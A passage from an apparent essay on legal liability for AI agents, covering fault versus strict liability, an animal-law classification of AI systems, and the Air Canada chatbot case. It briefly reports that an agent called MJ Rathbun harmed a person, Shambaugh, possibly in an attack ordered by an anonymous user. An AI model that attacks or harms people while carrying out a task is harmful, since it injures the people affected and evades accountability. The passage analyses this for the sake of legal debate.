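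Two articles in *Just Security* argue that current law doesn't hold AI developers sufficiently responsible. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. By contrast, The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes an article by the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch, who thinks tort law needs only targeted refinements.

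Farrar describes a proposal from the Harvard researchers Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, who take medieval English animal law as their model. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. They call a harmless system with a clear owner a Pomeranian, and a dangerous one with an owner a pit bull, which needs closer regulation. A low-risk system without an owner is a fox, and a high-risk one is a wolf.

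The AI agent MJ Rathbun is a borderline case. Its user could switch it off, so it resembled a dog with an owner. But while nobody knew who the user was, its victim had no one to hold liable, as if a wild fox had done the harm. An agent can therefore move between these categories even if its software stays the same, depending on whether its user comes forward. That makes registering users at least as important as choosing between fault and strict liability.

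### Whether payment settles moral responsibility

The European Union defends liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly. That reasoning supports making a developer pay even if all its staff acted well, so an order to pay under such a rule is not evidence that any of them acted badly.

An immunity doesn't show that someone is blameless. Suppose a user-in-charge sees the car heading for a cyclist, has plenty of time to brake, and does nothing because the car hasn't signalled them to take over. Under the British Act, this person may well commit no driving offence, but hardly anyone would think them blameless.

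Legal rules can still create duties that affect who is morally responsible. Kiener's strict answerability depends on a prior duty to guard against the harm, and with agents it is often unclear whether anyone had one. Once a law makes a company generally responsible for detecting problems, its managers can't sincerely say they thought that was someone else's job. If they neglect it, they are at fault, though they might not have been before the law.

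Strict liability also has a moral drawback, because a court that doesn't have to decide whether anyone was at fault may never find out. Moffatt's claim depended on fault, so the tribunal had to decide whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, and it publicly found that the airline had not. Under a strict rule, Moffatt could have received the same $650.88 without that finding. Someone in Shambaugh's position might reasonably prefer a slower case about fault, since it could force the user to produce the transcripts and reveal whether anyone had ordered the attack.
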